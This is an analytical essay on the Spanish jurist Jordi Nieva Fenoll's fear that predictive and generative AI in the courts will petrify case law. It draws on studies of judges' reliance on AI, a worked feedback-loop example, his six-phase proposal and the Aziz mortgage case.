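# Jordi Nieva Fenoll on predictive justice and the risk of petrified case law

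## What is predictive justice, and what does Nieva Fenoll fear from it?

Predictive justice is the use of software that infers from past data how a court will or should decide a case, or how much risk a person poses. Lawyers use such software to estimate their chances in court, and judges in parts of the United States consult it when deciding whether to release someone. In Spain, *How technology can improve the quality of justice* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026) includes tools that predict case outcomes among the AI systems now emerging in the justice system. On 28 January 2026, Spain's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, issued rules for judges' use of AI in its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial*.

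Jordi Nieva Fenoll is professor of procedural law at the University of Barcelona. He works on civil and criminal procedure and on evidence, where he argues that judges rely too much on intuition, for instance when deciding whether to believe a witness. He was among the first Spanish jurists to write about AI in the courts, and he wants courts to automate much of their routine work. But he fears that if AI produces new judgments from old ones, case law will stop evolving. He states this fear in a few sentences scattered across works mostly about other things, and it is not a finished theory.

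### Forecasting rulings and scoring people

"Predictive justice" can mean forecasting rulings or drafting them. To forecast a ruling, a program compares a dispute with earlier judgments and estimates how the court will decide, or which arguments have succeeded before. ROSS Intelligence, a legal search tool that Nieva Fenoll discussed in 2018, calculated rates of success in court. A forecast like this leaves the judge free to decide otherwise. But when the software also drafts the decision, its output joins the rulings from which lawyers and judges learn what the law means.

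The other activity is scoring a person's risk. The best-known example is COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely an accused or convicted person is to offend again. Nieva Fenoll (2022), in *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial*, reports that it weighs 137 items about the person, including sensitive ones such as home address and education. Judges use the result for pre-trial measures and release from prison, and sometimes alongside a guilty verdict. The manufacturer keeps the method secret, citing intellectual property. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted the program in *State v. Loomis* (2016), provided that judges treat the score as one factor among others. Spain has a similar but less controversial program, RisCanvi, which assesses the risk of violence in prison and of reoffending.

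A risk score is an estimate about a person. It does not interpret a statute, so it can do a great deal of harm without affecting case law in the strict sense.

Nieva Fenoll uses the word "predictive" for two kinds of tool. Early in an April 2023 article, reprinted as Nieva Fenoll (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y justicia*, he writes that tools of "predictive justice" already exist and still make very many errors, citing works about COMPAS and RisCanvi. Later he writes of "predictive rulings" in the style of ChatGPT, by which he means judgments that software generates from earlier judgments. His warning about case law appears in this later passage, so evidence against COMPAS does not by itself support it.

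### Case law and binding precedent in Spain

Spain belongs to the civil-law family, in which law comes chiefly from the legislature and judges apply it. Case law (*jurisprudencia*) is the body of court rulings that shows how the law is interpreted. Spanish lawyers also use the word in a stricter sense, to mean the doctrine that the Supreme Court establishes repeatedly when it interprets and applies statutes, custom and the general principles of law, so one ruling is not enough. Cordón Moreno (2016), in *Dificultades para la formación de la jurisprudencia, en especial sobre materias procesales*, takes this definition from article 1.6 of the Civil Code. Case law in this sense is not a source of law, but it complements the legal order, for example by clarifying words and filling gaps.

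Lower courts develop their own doctrines. Because there are many of these courts, their doctrines may conflict, and Cordón Moreno finds that they contradict each other on many questions, especially procedural ones. The Constitutional Court is different because a statute requires every Spanish judge to follow its interpretation of the Constitution.

Binding precedent is something stronger. Díaz García and Delgado Castro (2021), in *El civil law frente al precedente judicial vinculante*, start from the idea that a precedent is the legal reason behind an earlier decision. It binds when later judges follow that reason even where they think it the wrong way to decide. They borrow from the legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik a scale of four degrees, from strongest to weakest:

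- Formal binding force: a judgment that departs from the precedent is unlawful, and a higher court can overturn it.
- Prima facie binding force: a judge may lawfully depart for good reasons, but a higher court can still overturn the judgment.
- Additional support: the precedent counts as a solid argument and no more.
- Illustration: the precedent is merely a point of reference.

Only formal and prima facie force make a precedent binding in their sense.

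It is not obvious where the Spanish Supreme Court's doctrine falls on this scale, but on paper it binds judges fairly weakly. The Constitutional Court held in 1986 that a judge who departs arbitrarily, giving no reasons, from very settled case law may violate the right to effective judicial protection. This leaves room for a judge to depart from case law if they give reasons. According to Cordón Moreno, the ruling was also exceptional, meant for borderline cases in which the parties had no appeal that could have unified the doctrine.

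In practice, lower courts are more tightly bound. Among the academics whom Díaz García and Delgado Castro interviewed, the Spaniard Javier López Sánchez said that no text obliges lower courts to follow higher ones, but no judge wants to have a judgment annulled. Lorenzo Bujosa Vadell, also from Spain, added that a judge who contradicts higher courts too often may miss promotion. Moritz Brinkmann estimated that lower courts in Germany follow the highest court in 95 per cent of cases. That is one expert's estimate, but it suggests how uniform case law can become without a formal rule of precedent.

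Case law still changes, usually starting in the lower courts. A lower court decides against the prevailing doctrine because the judge thinks it mistaken or unjust for the case at hand. The losing party appeals. If the dispute reaches the Supreme Court, its judges can confirm their doctrine, refine it or abandon it. Brinkmann valued the fact that lower courts can always disagree and so give the higher court an occasion to reconsider its doctrine.

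In Spanish civil cases, contradictions between courts are a ground for cassation, the appeal to the Supreme Court on points of law. When Cordón Moreno wrote in 2016, this ground applied to the rules that govern people's rights and obligations but not to rules of procedure, which helps to explain why procedural doctrine was so inconsistent. The Supreme Court's judges also meet as a full chamber to address the court's own contradictions and agree on a criterion. The legislature can also end a contradiction by rewriting the statute.

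In systems with binding precedent, a court may distinguish a precedent, accepting it but finding the present case different, or overrule it, replacing the old rule with a new one. In either kind of system, case law changes without legislation only if a judge writes a ruling that differs from the earlier ones.

### What he has said since 2018

The first text is Nieva Fenoll's book *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial* (2018), whose title he reused for the 2022 article. One section is about whether judges are predictable. According to Onfray Vivanco's *Recesiones bibliográficas* (2019), an admiring review with many direct quotations, the book's answer is that judges, like the economy, are easy enough to explain afterwards but hard, though not impossible, to predict. Too many factors affect a decision, including the judge's ideology, the composition of the court, dislike of dissent within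 it and the expected reaction of other public authorities.

The chapter on judgments contains the earliest version of the warning. Nieva Fenoll imagines an application that decides by overwhelming statistical weight. It would always decide in the same way, without adapting to change, and its accumulating decisions would confirm its "prejudices". AI, he writes, "tends to fossilise decisions". According to Onfray Vivanco, he did not think this a reason for alarm, because he expected the judge to supervise and complete the machine's work. On legal argument, he noted that programs suggest points and earlier rulings, but thought it hard to go further except in simple procedures where the law always applies in the same way.

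Spanish judges must explain their decisions in a statement of reasons, which allows the losing party to contest them and guards against arbitrary rulings. In another section of the book, "The end of reasons?" (*¿El fin de la motivación?*), Nieva Fenoll expected these statements to survive but dwindle as courts came to trust algorithms. He noted that judges who copy and paste had already half abandoned them.

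His 2018 remarks on the high courts are more hopeful than the later texts, and rather at odds with the picture of a frozen law. He wrote that if those courts only defend precedents, AI will be able to do most of that work. The courts would then rule only when they had something new to say. He expected this to happen often, since law is like society, "alive and, therefore, changing". He took for granted that cases calling for something new would still reach them.

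Nieva Fenoll objected to precedent itself in an interview on 22 January 2020 with Díaz García and Delgado Castro, who spoke to thirty-two academics in ten countries of Latin America and Europe. They list him among nine who objected that binding precedent petrifies case law, though they do not quote him on that point. They do quote him as saying that precedent makes lower judges obey a hierarchy that he considers alien to judicial independence. Asked why lower courts follow the Supreme Court anyway, he said that judges dislike being overturned and that "a copy paste" is easier than an innovation.

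In that study, most of the Europeans shared his position and most of the Latin Americans disagreed. Seventeen of the thirty-two named legal certainty as an advantage of binding precedent, including López Sánchez, though he also worried about petrification. Many added that equal cases deserve equal treatment. The Argentine jurist Alberto Garay thought that courts would lag behind society only if judges could never depart from precedent. This seems a fair reply to Nieva Fenoll as far as formal rules go. It is weaker against his point about copying, since judges who copy out of convenience will do so even if they are allowed to depart from precedent.

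Nieva Fenoll uses the word "fossilisation" again in the 2022 article, when discussing programs that supply lawyers and judges with arguments and ready-made citations. He grants that these programs could end plagiarism and even encourage jurists who want to go beyond what already exists. But creative jurists are few, and such tools might make them rarer. Legal thinking could then become a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which reasonable pleadings receive wholly predictable answers, just as case law succumbs to "the fossilisation characteristic of the system of precedents".

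Nieva Fenoll attributes the fossilisation of case law to systems of precedent themselves, with no computer involved. He brings in AI as a comparison, warning that it could make legal thinking in general more rigid, as copy-and-paste tools already have. He wants lawyers to flee from this rigidity except in repetitive cases, where he sees automation as the only reasonable option. The article surveys where courts could use AI, but it begins and ends by describing a standstill he saw in the technology, and he says in closing that his warnings are for when progress speeds up again.

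That moment came within months, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nieva Fenoll states the fear most plainly in his April 2023 article, first published in the journal *Actualidad Civil* under a title that translates as "Losing control: towards a judicial dystopia?". The article is mainly about power. He thinks private technology companies could end up controlling the courts, and he proposes that states build their own system in six stages. His warning comes in the fifth stage, building the software, where he rejects the shortcut of loading all existing judgments into the system and letting it generate rulings as ChatGPT generates text.

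He predicts "an immense failure". The system would inherit old errors and biases that would be very hard to correct. Most important for this subject, "case law would stop evolving", because new rulings would be a mass of cut-and-paste with nothing creative or suited to the particular case. He objects to one way of building the tool, and in the same passage he assumes that a better one is possible, given data on why judges decide as they do.

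Nieva Fenoll's emphasis shifts between these texts. In 2018 he argues that AI fossilises decisions. In 2022 he argues that precedent fossilises case law and that AI may do something similar to legal thinking. By 2023 his claim is that AI stops case law itself. He cites both earlier works in 2023, but on other points, and he does not present the three claims as one argument that grows sharper. In the interview and both articles, he expresses a dislike of copying, which he first observed in human judges.

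His latest known statement of the warning dates from April 2023, and no later one has come to light from 2025 or 2026. His comparison with ChatGPT therefore refers to the program as it was in its first months. Nieva Fenoll's *Inteligência Artificial e Processo Judicial* (2025), a revised second edition of the Brazilian translation of his book, keeps the section headings of 2018, including those on the end of reasons and the new role of the high courts. The word "fossilisation" is still used in Spain. Perich Sene and Sanchez Perez (2026), in *Inteligencia Artificial Justicia Y Estado De Derecho*, name "doctrinal fossilisation" as one of the four main risks of AI for the rule of law, along with invented content, opaque systems and judges who hand their moral responsibility to a machine.

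## How would learning from old judgments stop case law from changing?

The steps of Nieva Fenoll's argument are spread across his 2022 and 2023 articles, and some come from passages about evidence or risk scores. Together they make a fuller argument than any single passage, but he did not combine them himself.

### The steps of the argument

Nieva Fenoll argued in 2022 that terms like "machine learning" refer only to a program that collects a great deal of data and compares it with the data it already has. Such a program can change how it decides only by using past data. He thinks human creativity does not depend in the same way on what people already know, because people can improvise.

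A program that learns from old rulings also learns their mistakes. Nieva Fenoll raised this problem in 2022 about a tool that would use earlier cases to suggest what might have happened in a new one. If courts judged the earlier cases wrongly, which people rarely find out, the tool would repeat the errors. In 2023 he extended the point to whole judgments, which he expected to carry so many biases from past eras that too many rulings would be ridiculous.

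Court records from Los Angeles suggest how such errors can go unnoticed. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that creditors had won because the debtor did not respond. They found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough to rule out any judgment, 10 per cent should have ended in a smaller award, and 32 per cent needed amendment before judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had the most serious defects. A program trained on those outcomes would learn that the court always grants the request. The researchers avoided this by having three law students relabel each case, which took each student about 14 minutes. Developers can therefore avoid inheriting old errors, but doing so takes a lot of human work.

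Nieva Fenoll wrote in 2022 that judges in any country follow several ideological patterns, and that if one of these has a majority, AI will make it prevail. He does not explain how, except to say that AI relies on past decisions. A likely reason is that a tool built to give one answer gives the most common one every time. If 80 per cent of past rulings adopted one interpretation of a law, that interpretation would then appear in 100 per cent of the tool's proposals.

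Lawyers adapt to this, and the software's predictions then come true partly because lawyers and courts relied on them. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy of the 2022 article. Nieva Fenoll thinks it has already happened to some extent with simpler tools. He calls case law databases "our first artificial intelligence" and complains of judgments whose arguments plainly come from too much searching and copying. He concedes that such tools could also free creative jurists, but this does little to change this step of his argument because he thinks there are few such jurists.

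Finally, the new rulings go back into the system. Nieva Fenoll's example is COMPAS, the American risk-assessment program. He warns that such a tool may fall into "the worst version of confirmation bias" as it adds to its own database. It contributes to more convictions in certain groups, those convictions feed the algorithm, and the algorithm discriminates more.

He presents this as something that can happen, but the studies he cites do not test it. They examine whether COMPAS is accurate and whether it is racist. He calls it "undoubtedly racist", but he also cites a *Washington Post* article by Sam Corbett-Davies and three colleagues whose title describes the bias as "actually not that clear". COMPAS is also an imperfect comparison for case law. Researchers can check a risk score, at least roughly, against what the person later did. They have no such outside check for a reading of a statute,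 so a loop in case law might be harder to notice.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers and does not come from Nieva Fenoll. Suppose a statute allows two readings, A and B. Of 100 past rulings, 80 adopt A and 20 adopt B. Judges' views have since shifted, and 60 per cent would now choose B. If they decide the next 100 cases unaided, 60 rulings adopt B, making it the more common reading among the new rulings.

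Now suppose that a tool proposes A every time, because A is more common in the record. Judges follow it in 90 of 100 cases and decide the other 10 freely, choosing A in 4 and B in 6. The total is 94 for A and 6 for B. Most judges prefer B, but anyone reading the rulings would conclude that A has more support than ever.

| The next 100 rulings | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide unaided | 40 | 60 |
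| Tool proposes A, judges follow it in 10 cases | 46 | 54 |
| Tool proposes A, judges follow it in 50 cases | 70 | 30 |
| Tool proposes A, judges follow it in 90 cases | 94 | 6 |

Adding the 94 new rulings for A and the 6 for B to the old ones raises A's share of the whole record from 80 to 87 per cent. Further rounds move it towards a limit of 94 per cent, as long as judges still decide one case in ten freely. The loop makes the record more lopsided, but most of the damage comes in the first round, because judges follow the tool. If they follow it in more than about one case in six, B never reaches half of the new rulings and the tool keeps proposing A.

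Whether case law freezes also depends on the tool's design. Suppose the tool proposes A and B in the same proportions as the latest 100 rulings. Judges still follow it in 90 cases, but B now gains a little each round and becomes the majority in the fourteenth, so the law changes slowly instead of freezing. However, such a tool would give different answers in identical cases, which few people would want from a court.

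### How often do judges follow the tool?

The 90 in the example is an assumption, and there is still little evidence on how far judges defer to AI. In the largest experiment, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts in Pakistan into three groups. The first group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and general training on technology and law. The third received only the general training.

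According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, judges asked JudgeGPT to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own in only about a fifth of their requests. Training made judges more likely to decide the case themselves and use the assistant only to write up their reasons. This is fairly reassuring, but a share of requests cannot replace the 90 in the example, because it does not measure how often a judge adopted the AI's view of the law. JudgeGPT also ran on GPT-4, a now old model, and judges may defer more to a better one.

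The Los Angeles project tested reliance more directly. Worledge and her colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt cases with or without an AI assistant that supported its recommendations with quotes from the case files. On the average legal requirement, students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that students without the assistant avoided.

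These students were mostly checking facts, such as the date of a last payment, and could verify them in the quoted document, but a judge choosing between readings A and B has no document that settles the matter. The session also lasted only four hours, and the researchers warn that people may come to rely on the tool too much over weeks or months.

A tool can influence judges who never copy from it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of anchoring in judges. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. A judge who reads the tool's proposal for A before thinking about the case may find A more natural.

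American federal judges commonly use AI, but mostly only occasionally. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* describes a survey sent to 500 judges, of whom 112 replied. Of those who replied, 22.4 per cent used AI weekly or daily, and over a third had never used any of the listed tools for work. Judges used AI most often for legal research. Only six appellate judges replied, so the survey provides little evidence about the courts that do most to shape doctrine.

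### Change from above

Higher courts also shape case law. Suppose one of the disputes in the example reaches the Supreme Court, which adopts B, and the developers set the system to give that ruling decisive weight. The tool now proposes B. If judges follow it in 90 cases and split the other 10 as before, the next hundred rulings are 96 to 4 for B. Judges' deference to the tool, which previously hid the shift toward B, now spreads it faster than judges would have done without the tool.

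The dispute still has to reach the Supreme Court. Any of the ninety-four parties who lost because of reading A might appeal, but a lawyer who sees those figures may well advise against it. In Spain, contradictions between lower courts can themselves allow an appeal to the Supreme Court, but these have also become rarer.

Giving more weight to recent rulings is a simpler remedy, but its benefit is limited because once judges are following the tool, the most recent hundred rulings are the ones that split 94 to 6. Marking the cases that judges decided without the tool and counting them separately would work better. In the example, those cases split 4 to 6, which correctly points to B, though ten cases are too few to be sure.

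A new statute can also let case law change, since rulings on the old wording may no longer apply. But at first the tool has no rulings on the new wording to learn from, and someone has to make sure it stops relying on the old ones.

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested how well five language models recognise that a precedent has been overruled. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which cases it had overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named every one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.3 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 71.2 per cent. In one failure, a model named only one of the two precedents that *Payne v. Tennessee* had overruled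 in 1991.

GPT-5 was right in 82.5 per cent of the cases decided since 1954, against 35.3 per cent of those decided before 1882. The recent figure matters more for a working court. Missing about one change in six would still be a serious fault in a system that drafts rulings, especially since these decisions announced the change openly. Courts often narrow a precedent without saying that they are abandoning it, and the test left out such cases. However, the models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger. The experiment is better evidence that courts should test for this fault than that current systems still have it.

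Software can make change harder even when it reads the law correctly. Worledge and her colleagues built their assistant so that court staff can add, edit or remove one legal requirement without much effect on the others, but they acknowledge that putting a court's practice into software still increases the work and skill needed to change it. An assistant that saves time could also make some changes easier. Several judges at the Los Angeles court were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, even though it would make manual review more expensive, and the assistant could make that reading affordable.

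Nieva Fenoll wrote in 2022 that the people who control an algorithm can change how it behaves, although he thought this very difficult and expected that it would often mean starting again with a new tool. He proposed that jurists constantly review the system alongside programmers, and the freezing of case law he describes happens when nobody does this well enough.

### Creativity and prediction

Of Nieva Fenoll's premises, the claim that machines are not creative has held up worst. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed an AI proof, released by OpenAI, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximately best solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. An AI system trained on past mathematics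 can therefore produce something new. Nieva Fenoll did qualify his claim, writing that AI was incapable of surpassing itself "at least for the moment".

A program cannot establish that a new reading of a statute is right in the way it can check a mathematical proof. A new reading becomes case law only if judges adopt it.

Even a very creative model could help stop case law from changing if courts used it only to predict rulings. A predictive tool succeeds when it matches what judges decide. If a lawyer has a strong argument that no court has accepted, a good predictor will probably forecast defeat. The forecast may be correct, but it gives the judge no reason to reject the argument.

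Even so, a predictor can depart from the majority of old rulings. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court data to learn the preferences of the sitting justices. It correctly predicted about 82 per cent of cases and 74 per cent of individual votes in the court's most recent term. Such a predictor, given good information about today's judges, should propose B in the worked example, because most of them would choose it. But once judges start adopting its forecasts, their rulings are no longer independent evidence of what they think.

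A lawyer can also ask a general language model for the best possible argument for B. Such models learn from much more than judgments, including statutes, dissenting opinions and academic criticism of the courts. This gives Nieva Fenoll's concession about creative jurists more weight than he gave it in 2022, because even a lawyer with little imagination can put a new argument before a judge if a model can construct one.

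### Precedent and sympathy

The best-known experiment on how a language model decides cases gives his worry some support. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students given the same task resembled the model.

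Posner and Saran (2025) add that changing the instructions made no difference. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by the AI model Claude and lightly edited by them, they report asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always treated them as legally irrelevant.

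Nieva Fenoll fears roughly this kind of system, one that follows precedent where judges would depart from it. But departing from precedent out of sympathy for a defendant is not the same as reading the law in a new way. Some such departures lead to better doctrine, though others are just unequal treatment. The experiment also used only one case and a model that is now well out of date.

The result also complicates Nieva Fenoll's account of what AI inherits. If GPT-4o had absorbed the way judges really decide, sympathy should have affected it too. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an explanation Posner offered in an April 2026 lecture. He said AI learns the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not the motives behind it. Nieva Fenoll similarly wrote in 2023 that judges' real reasons go well beyond what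 they put in a judgment, which is why he wanted to collect those reasons separately. A system trained on judgments may therefore be more rigid than the judges who wrote them.

It may also be more uniform. In another experiment Posner described in the lecture, human judges were inconsistent in deciding which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models from different families largely agree, even with different settings and prompts, and that people disagree much more. Buying from several suppliers might therefore do little to preserve variety. If judges in Barcelona and Seville consult different models and receive the same answer, their courts may never develop the conflicting doctrines that would bring the question before the Supreme Court.

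## What does he accept for the sake of speed and consistency, and on what conditions?

For a large share of civil disputes, Nieva Fenoll would be glad if the courts of Barcelona and Seville always gave the same answer. He thinks their outcome is obvious from the documents, and that slow courts mainly help people who do not want to pay.

### The cases he would hand over

Nieva Fenoll's main example is the payment order (*proceso monitorio*), a short procedure in which a documented debt becomes enforceable if the debtor does not object. In his 2022 article, he says practically all payment orders are identical in substance, even though the parties and sums change. He says the same of many evictions and some mass claims against banks. Very often nobody contests these cases, the documents are nearly always the same, and anyone can predict the decision. Courts already handle them with standard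 forms, but he thinks this still wastes an incredible amount of staff time.

He sketches an app for payment orders. The creditor enters the debtor's name and the sum, and uploads the document that proves the debt. The app sends the order and warns the debtor that objecting will start a court case, and that losing the case may bring a penalty. If the debtor doesn't object, the claim is settled. He imagines a similar platform for uncontested divorces, which would declare the divorce, calculate maintenance and start dividing the property, leaving courts to adjust the money later. To enforce money judgments, a program would search databases for the debtor's assets and pick the one easiest to sell, weighing the creditor's benefit against the harm to the debtor.

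He estimates that cases which now take months or years could end in about ten days at most if the legislature also cut deadlines drastically. Debtors who use the courts' slowness to gain time would then have no reason to hold out, so fewer disputes would reach court. He has no trial or data to support the ten-day figure. He also found the best-known experiment, Estonia's automated handling of claims up to €7,000, rather disappointing because it could not cope with unusual cases.

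In 2023 Nieva Fenoll added that automation would produce far fewer errors in repetitive cases, because the human factor would disappear, but he gives no error rates. He points out that court staff have for decades handled the most repetitive cases from start to finish, including the judgment. The Los Angeles audit by Worledge and her colleagues supports him in part, since it found that the court had overlooked serious defects. But some of those undefended cases should have ended in a smaller award, so they are less obvious than he suggests.

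Repetitive cases are also very common. According to Peralta Gutiérrez, payment claims can make up as much as 60 per cent of Spanish civil cases, and almost three million enforcement proceedings are under way. Spain has run pilot programmes to automate payment claims in Murcia and Cáceres, and the judicial council's documentation centre has developed automated drafting for flight claims. An exception for repetitive cases could therefore cover more than half of civil litigation. Nieva Fenoll seems comfortable with this, as the only serious problem he sees in automating such cases is that many lawyers would lose work.

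### Judges and intuition

Nieva Fenoll thinks that human judges frequently do not reason their way to a decision, though opponents of automated judgments often assume they do. Instead, he writes, they form an intuition about what happened and then arrange the statement of reasons to reach the result that seems fair. The judgment stands if a higher court finds those reasons reasonable, but that court may be relying on intuition too. He compares this intuition to the "clinical eye" that doctors trusted before they had diagnostic tests, and thinks judges urgently need to move beyond it, as doctors did. A tool could, for example, remind a judge to consider how far away a witness stood, how good the light was and whether the witness was under stress.

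Nieva Fenoll (2022) goes further in *Technology and fundamental rights in the judicial process*, calling each judge's individual view variable and insecure. He says that a machine's proposals would be predictable and, in scientific terms, obviously better, and that people would stop trying their luck in court. Yet he also insists that laws cannot be static, and he regards judges' work as essential for adapting them to the times, which requires looking closely at the situation in which they apply. He makes the same point in a short essay for general readers, *Artificial intelligence and fundamental rights in the judicial process*, where he accepts that this adaptation makes the law less predictable than a programmer might like.

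So he defends human judges because they are needed in cases where the law ought to change, not because they decide ordinary cases better.

### Where he draws the line

In the 2022 survey, he says courts may automate procedures but not judging, "except in truly repetitive cases". He calls this an ethical limit that nobody should ever cross, because beyond it programmers and whoever influences them would dispense justice instead of judges. A machine would also give the same treatment to people whose situations look identical but whose social and economic circumstances are very different. José Bonet Navarro, another Spanish scholar of procedure, would let machines decide more.

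Nieva Fenoll does not define "truly repetitive", and repetition alone is evidently not enough for him. In his English article he names pre-trial detention, where judges tend to reuse the same reasons, as a "somewhat frightening" example of what a machine might take over. He finds the danger minimal when nobody opposes the claim, as in many evictions and payment orders. The lack of opposition seems to matter to him at least as much as how similar the cases are. But it is a fairly weak guarantee, since people also fail to respond because they are frightened, badly advised or unaware that they have a defence.

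Elsewhere, the tool offers criteria and the judge decides. It might list the tests of sound expert evidence that American courts take from the *Daubert* case, or the factors that psychologists link to reoffending. Nieva Fenoll adds that it must not produce assessments for the judge to copy. This is a sensible way to address deference, since a judge can't adopt a proposal that the tool never makes. However, he also says AI may help draft legal reasoning, and a judge can easily copy a draft. On this point, he says only that the judge's view will always remain individual.

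He also expects written argument to shrink. Parties might one day plead by ticking boxes in a prepared questionnaire, with full statements of reasons only in the most complex cases. Most routine cases would then leave no reasoning for a later judge to criticise or develop.

### The six phases

The state-built system that Nieva Fenoll proposed in 2023 would take shape in six phases:

1. Recruitment: the state hires mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers, and perhaps psychologists and sociologists. It checks their personalities as well as their skills, to keep out fanatics, and gives them the same guarantees of independence as judges.
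2. Aims: the state chooses which simple cases to automate, with alerts so that a judge can halt a case that turns out to be different. It also decides where else AI may help, chiefly in enforcement, interim measures, evidence and legal drafting.
3. Legislation: parliament approves these aims by a wide majority, in a law that specifies where the machine replaces the judge and where it never may.
4. Data collection: judges and court clerks record why they decide as they do.
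5. Building: the engineers turn those data into software.
6. Disclosure: the state opens the algorithms to litigants and their lawyers.

The data collection is the most original part of his proposal. Judges would fill in questionnaires, ideally in every case but at first only in a selection. They would explain, in more depth than a statement of reasons usually does, why they preferred one interpretation of the law, believed a witness or trusted an expert. Legal scholars would help write the questions.

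A judge might apply reading A of a statute and write that it fits the wording, then add in the questionnaire that reading B seemed fairer but the appeal court would have overturned a ruling for B. A system trained only on judgments would count one more ruling for A, while a system that also had the questionnaire could register that support for A was weak. This example is not Nieva Fenoll's, but it suggests how his data might weaken the feedback loop in which old rulings generate new ones.

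However, he says in the same article that judges often cannot say with certainty why they decide as they do, so they may write down a respectable reason instead of the real one. He expects psychologists to help with this but does not describe a method. Judges may also hesitate to admit to a hunch if the losing party could read it, and he does not say whether the answers would be confidential. Courts would also have to keep collecting answers after the system was running to keep up with changing views, above all from judges who were deciding without its help.

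For building the tool, he rejects the shortcut of a ChatGPT-style generator. He predicts that, besides the harm to case law, its failure would discredit the AI tool and its use in the courts. This concern suggests that he does not oppose judicial AI as such. He thinks engineers with good data on judges' reasons could build the better version sooner than people expect. But the shortcut is more tempting now than when he wrote, because general language models can draft a plausible judgment without anyone collecting questionnaires first.

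Disclosure matters to him because a litigant cannot persuade a machine by appealing to fairness. His English article explains that the only way to contest an automated ruling would be to show how the algorithm had gone wrong in that case. He accepts that nobody can check an algorithm at a glance, but asks that technical review always be possible. Even this would be difficult for a large language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical values learned in training. A litigant would probably learn more by testing the model on variations of the case than by reading its code.

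### Would his alert have caught *Aziz*?

A real case can test whether these safeguards would let the law change, though Nieva Fenoll does not apply his plan to it himself.

Mohamed Aziz took out a mortgage of €138,000 from a Catalan savings bank in 2007 and fell behind on the payments the following year. The bank began enforcement in 2009. Aziz did not appear, nobody bid at the auction, and the bank acquired his home for half its value. He was evicted in January 2011. Spanish law did not allow him to object in the enforcement proceedings that the loan's terms were unfair. Shortly before the eviction, he brought a separate claim in a commercial court in Barcelona, which had no power to suspend the enforcement. Its judge asked the EU Court of Justice whether these rules were compatible with European consumer law. The EU court held in March 2013 that they were not (case C-415/11). Two months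 later, Spain changed its law so that debtors could contest a mortgage enforcement on the grounds of unfair terms.

Nieva Fenoll's plan lets a judge halt an automated case that the judge notices is different, and the system issues alerts to make this possible. The enforcement against Aziz was ordinary. He had not responded, the papers were in order, and the bank relied on standard terms. The fault lay in a rule that applied to every such case, so an alert designed to find unusual cases would most likely not have flagged this one. The plan also lets a debtor stop an enforcement by giving notice, but Aziz gave none in those proceedings. However, the human court did not stop the enforcement either.

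The law changed because Aziz brought a separate claim and a judge took it seriously. Automating enforcement would still allow such claims but make them harder to bring. The enforcement against Aziz lasted almost two years, and he sued only at the end. In a ten-day procedure he would probably have lost his home before he found a lawyer with a new argument. He could still have sued afterwards (the Barcelona judge referred the question to Luxembourg some months after the eviction), but people have less reason to fight for a home they have already lost.

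The separate claim might not reach a human judge either. According to a footnote in the 2022 article, the mass claims against banks that Nieva Fenoll has in mind are actions by individuals over the general terms of mortgage loans. Aziz's claim was of this type. It was unusual in 2011, but by 2020 there were so many such claims that the judicial council was assigning them to particular courts. A system that sorted cases by subject would put the next claimant like Aziz straight into the automated group. Nieva Fenoll also suggests penalties for parties who submit unusual evidence to delay a case, but a debtor with a new argument may at first look much like one who is stalling.

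An alert that compared cases would work better, for instance by flagging that thousands of enforcements relied on the same harsh clause. Courts could also send a random sample of routine cases to judges who have time to read them properly. Once the law had changed, a program could usefully check every loan contract for terms that courts had already found unfair.

### The rules in late 2026

Spanish law is stricter than Nieva Fenoll about routine cases and looser about difficult ones. *Spain* (2025), the Blavatnik School of Government's survey of AI in criminal justice, explains that Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 limits automated actions to simple tasks that require no legal interpretation, such as numbering files, issuing certificates or declaring a decision final. These actions need no human involvement in the individual case, but staff must be able to trace, switch off and reverse them. Deciding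 an eviction, even an undefended one, goes well beyond these examples.

In an assisted action, the system drafts all or part of a complex document that can serve as the basis for a judicial decision. The draft becomes a ruling only when the judge or another competent official validates it and takes responsibility for it. A complete draft is hard to reconcile with Nieva Fenoll's wish that the tool not give judges assessments to copy.

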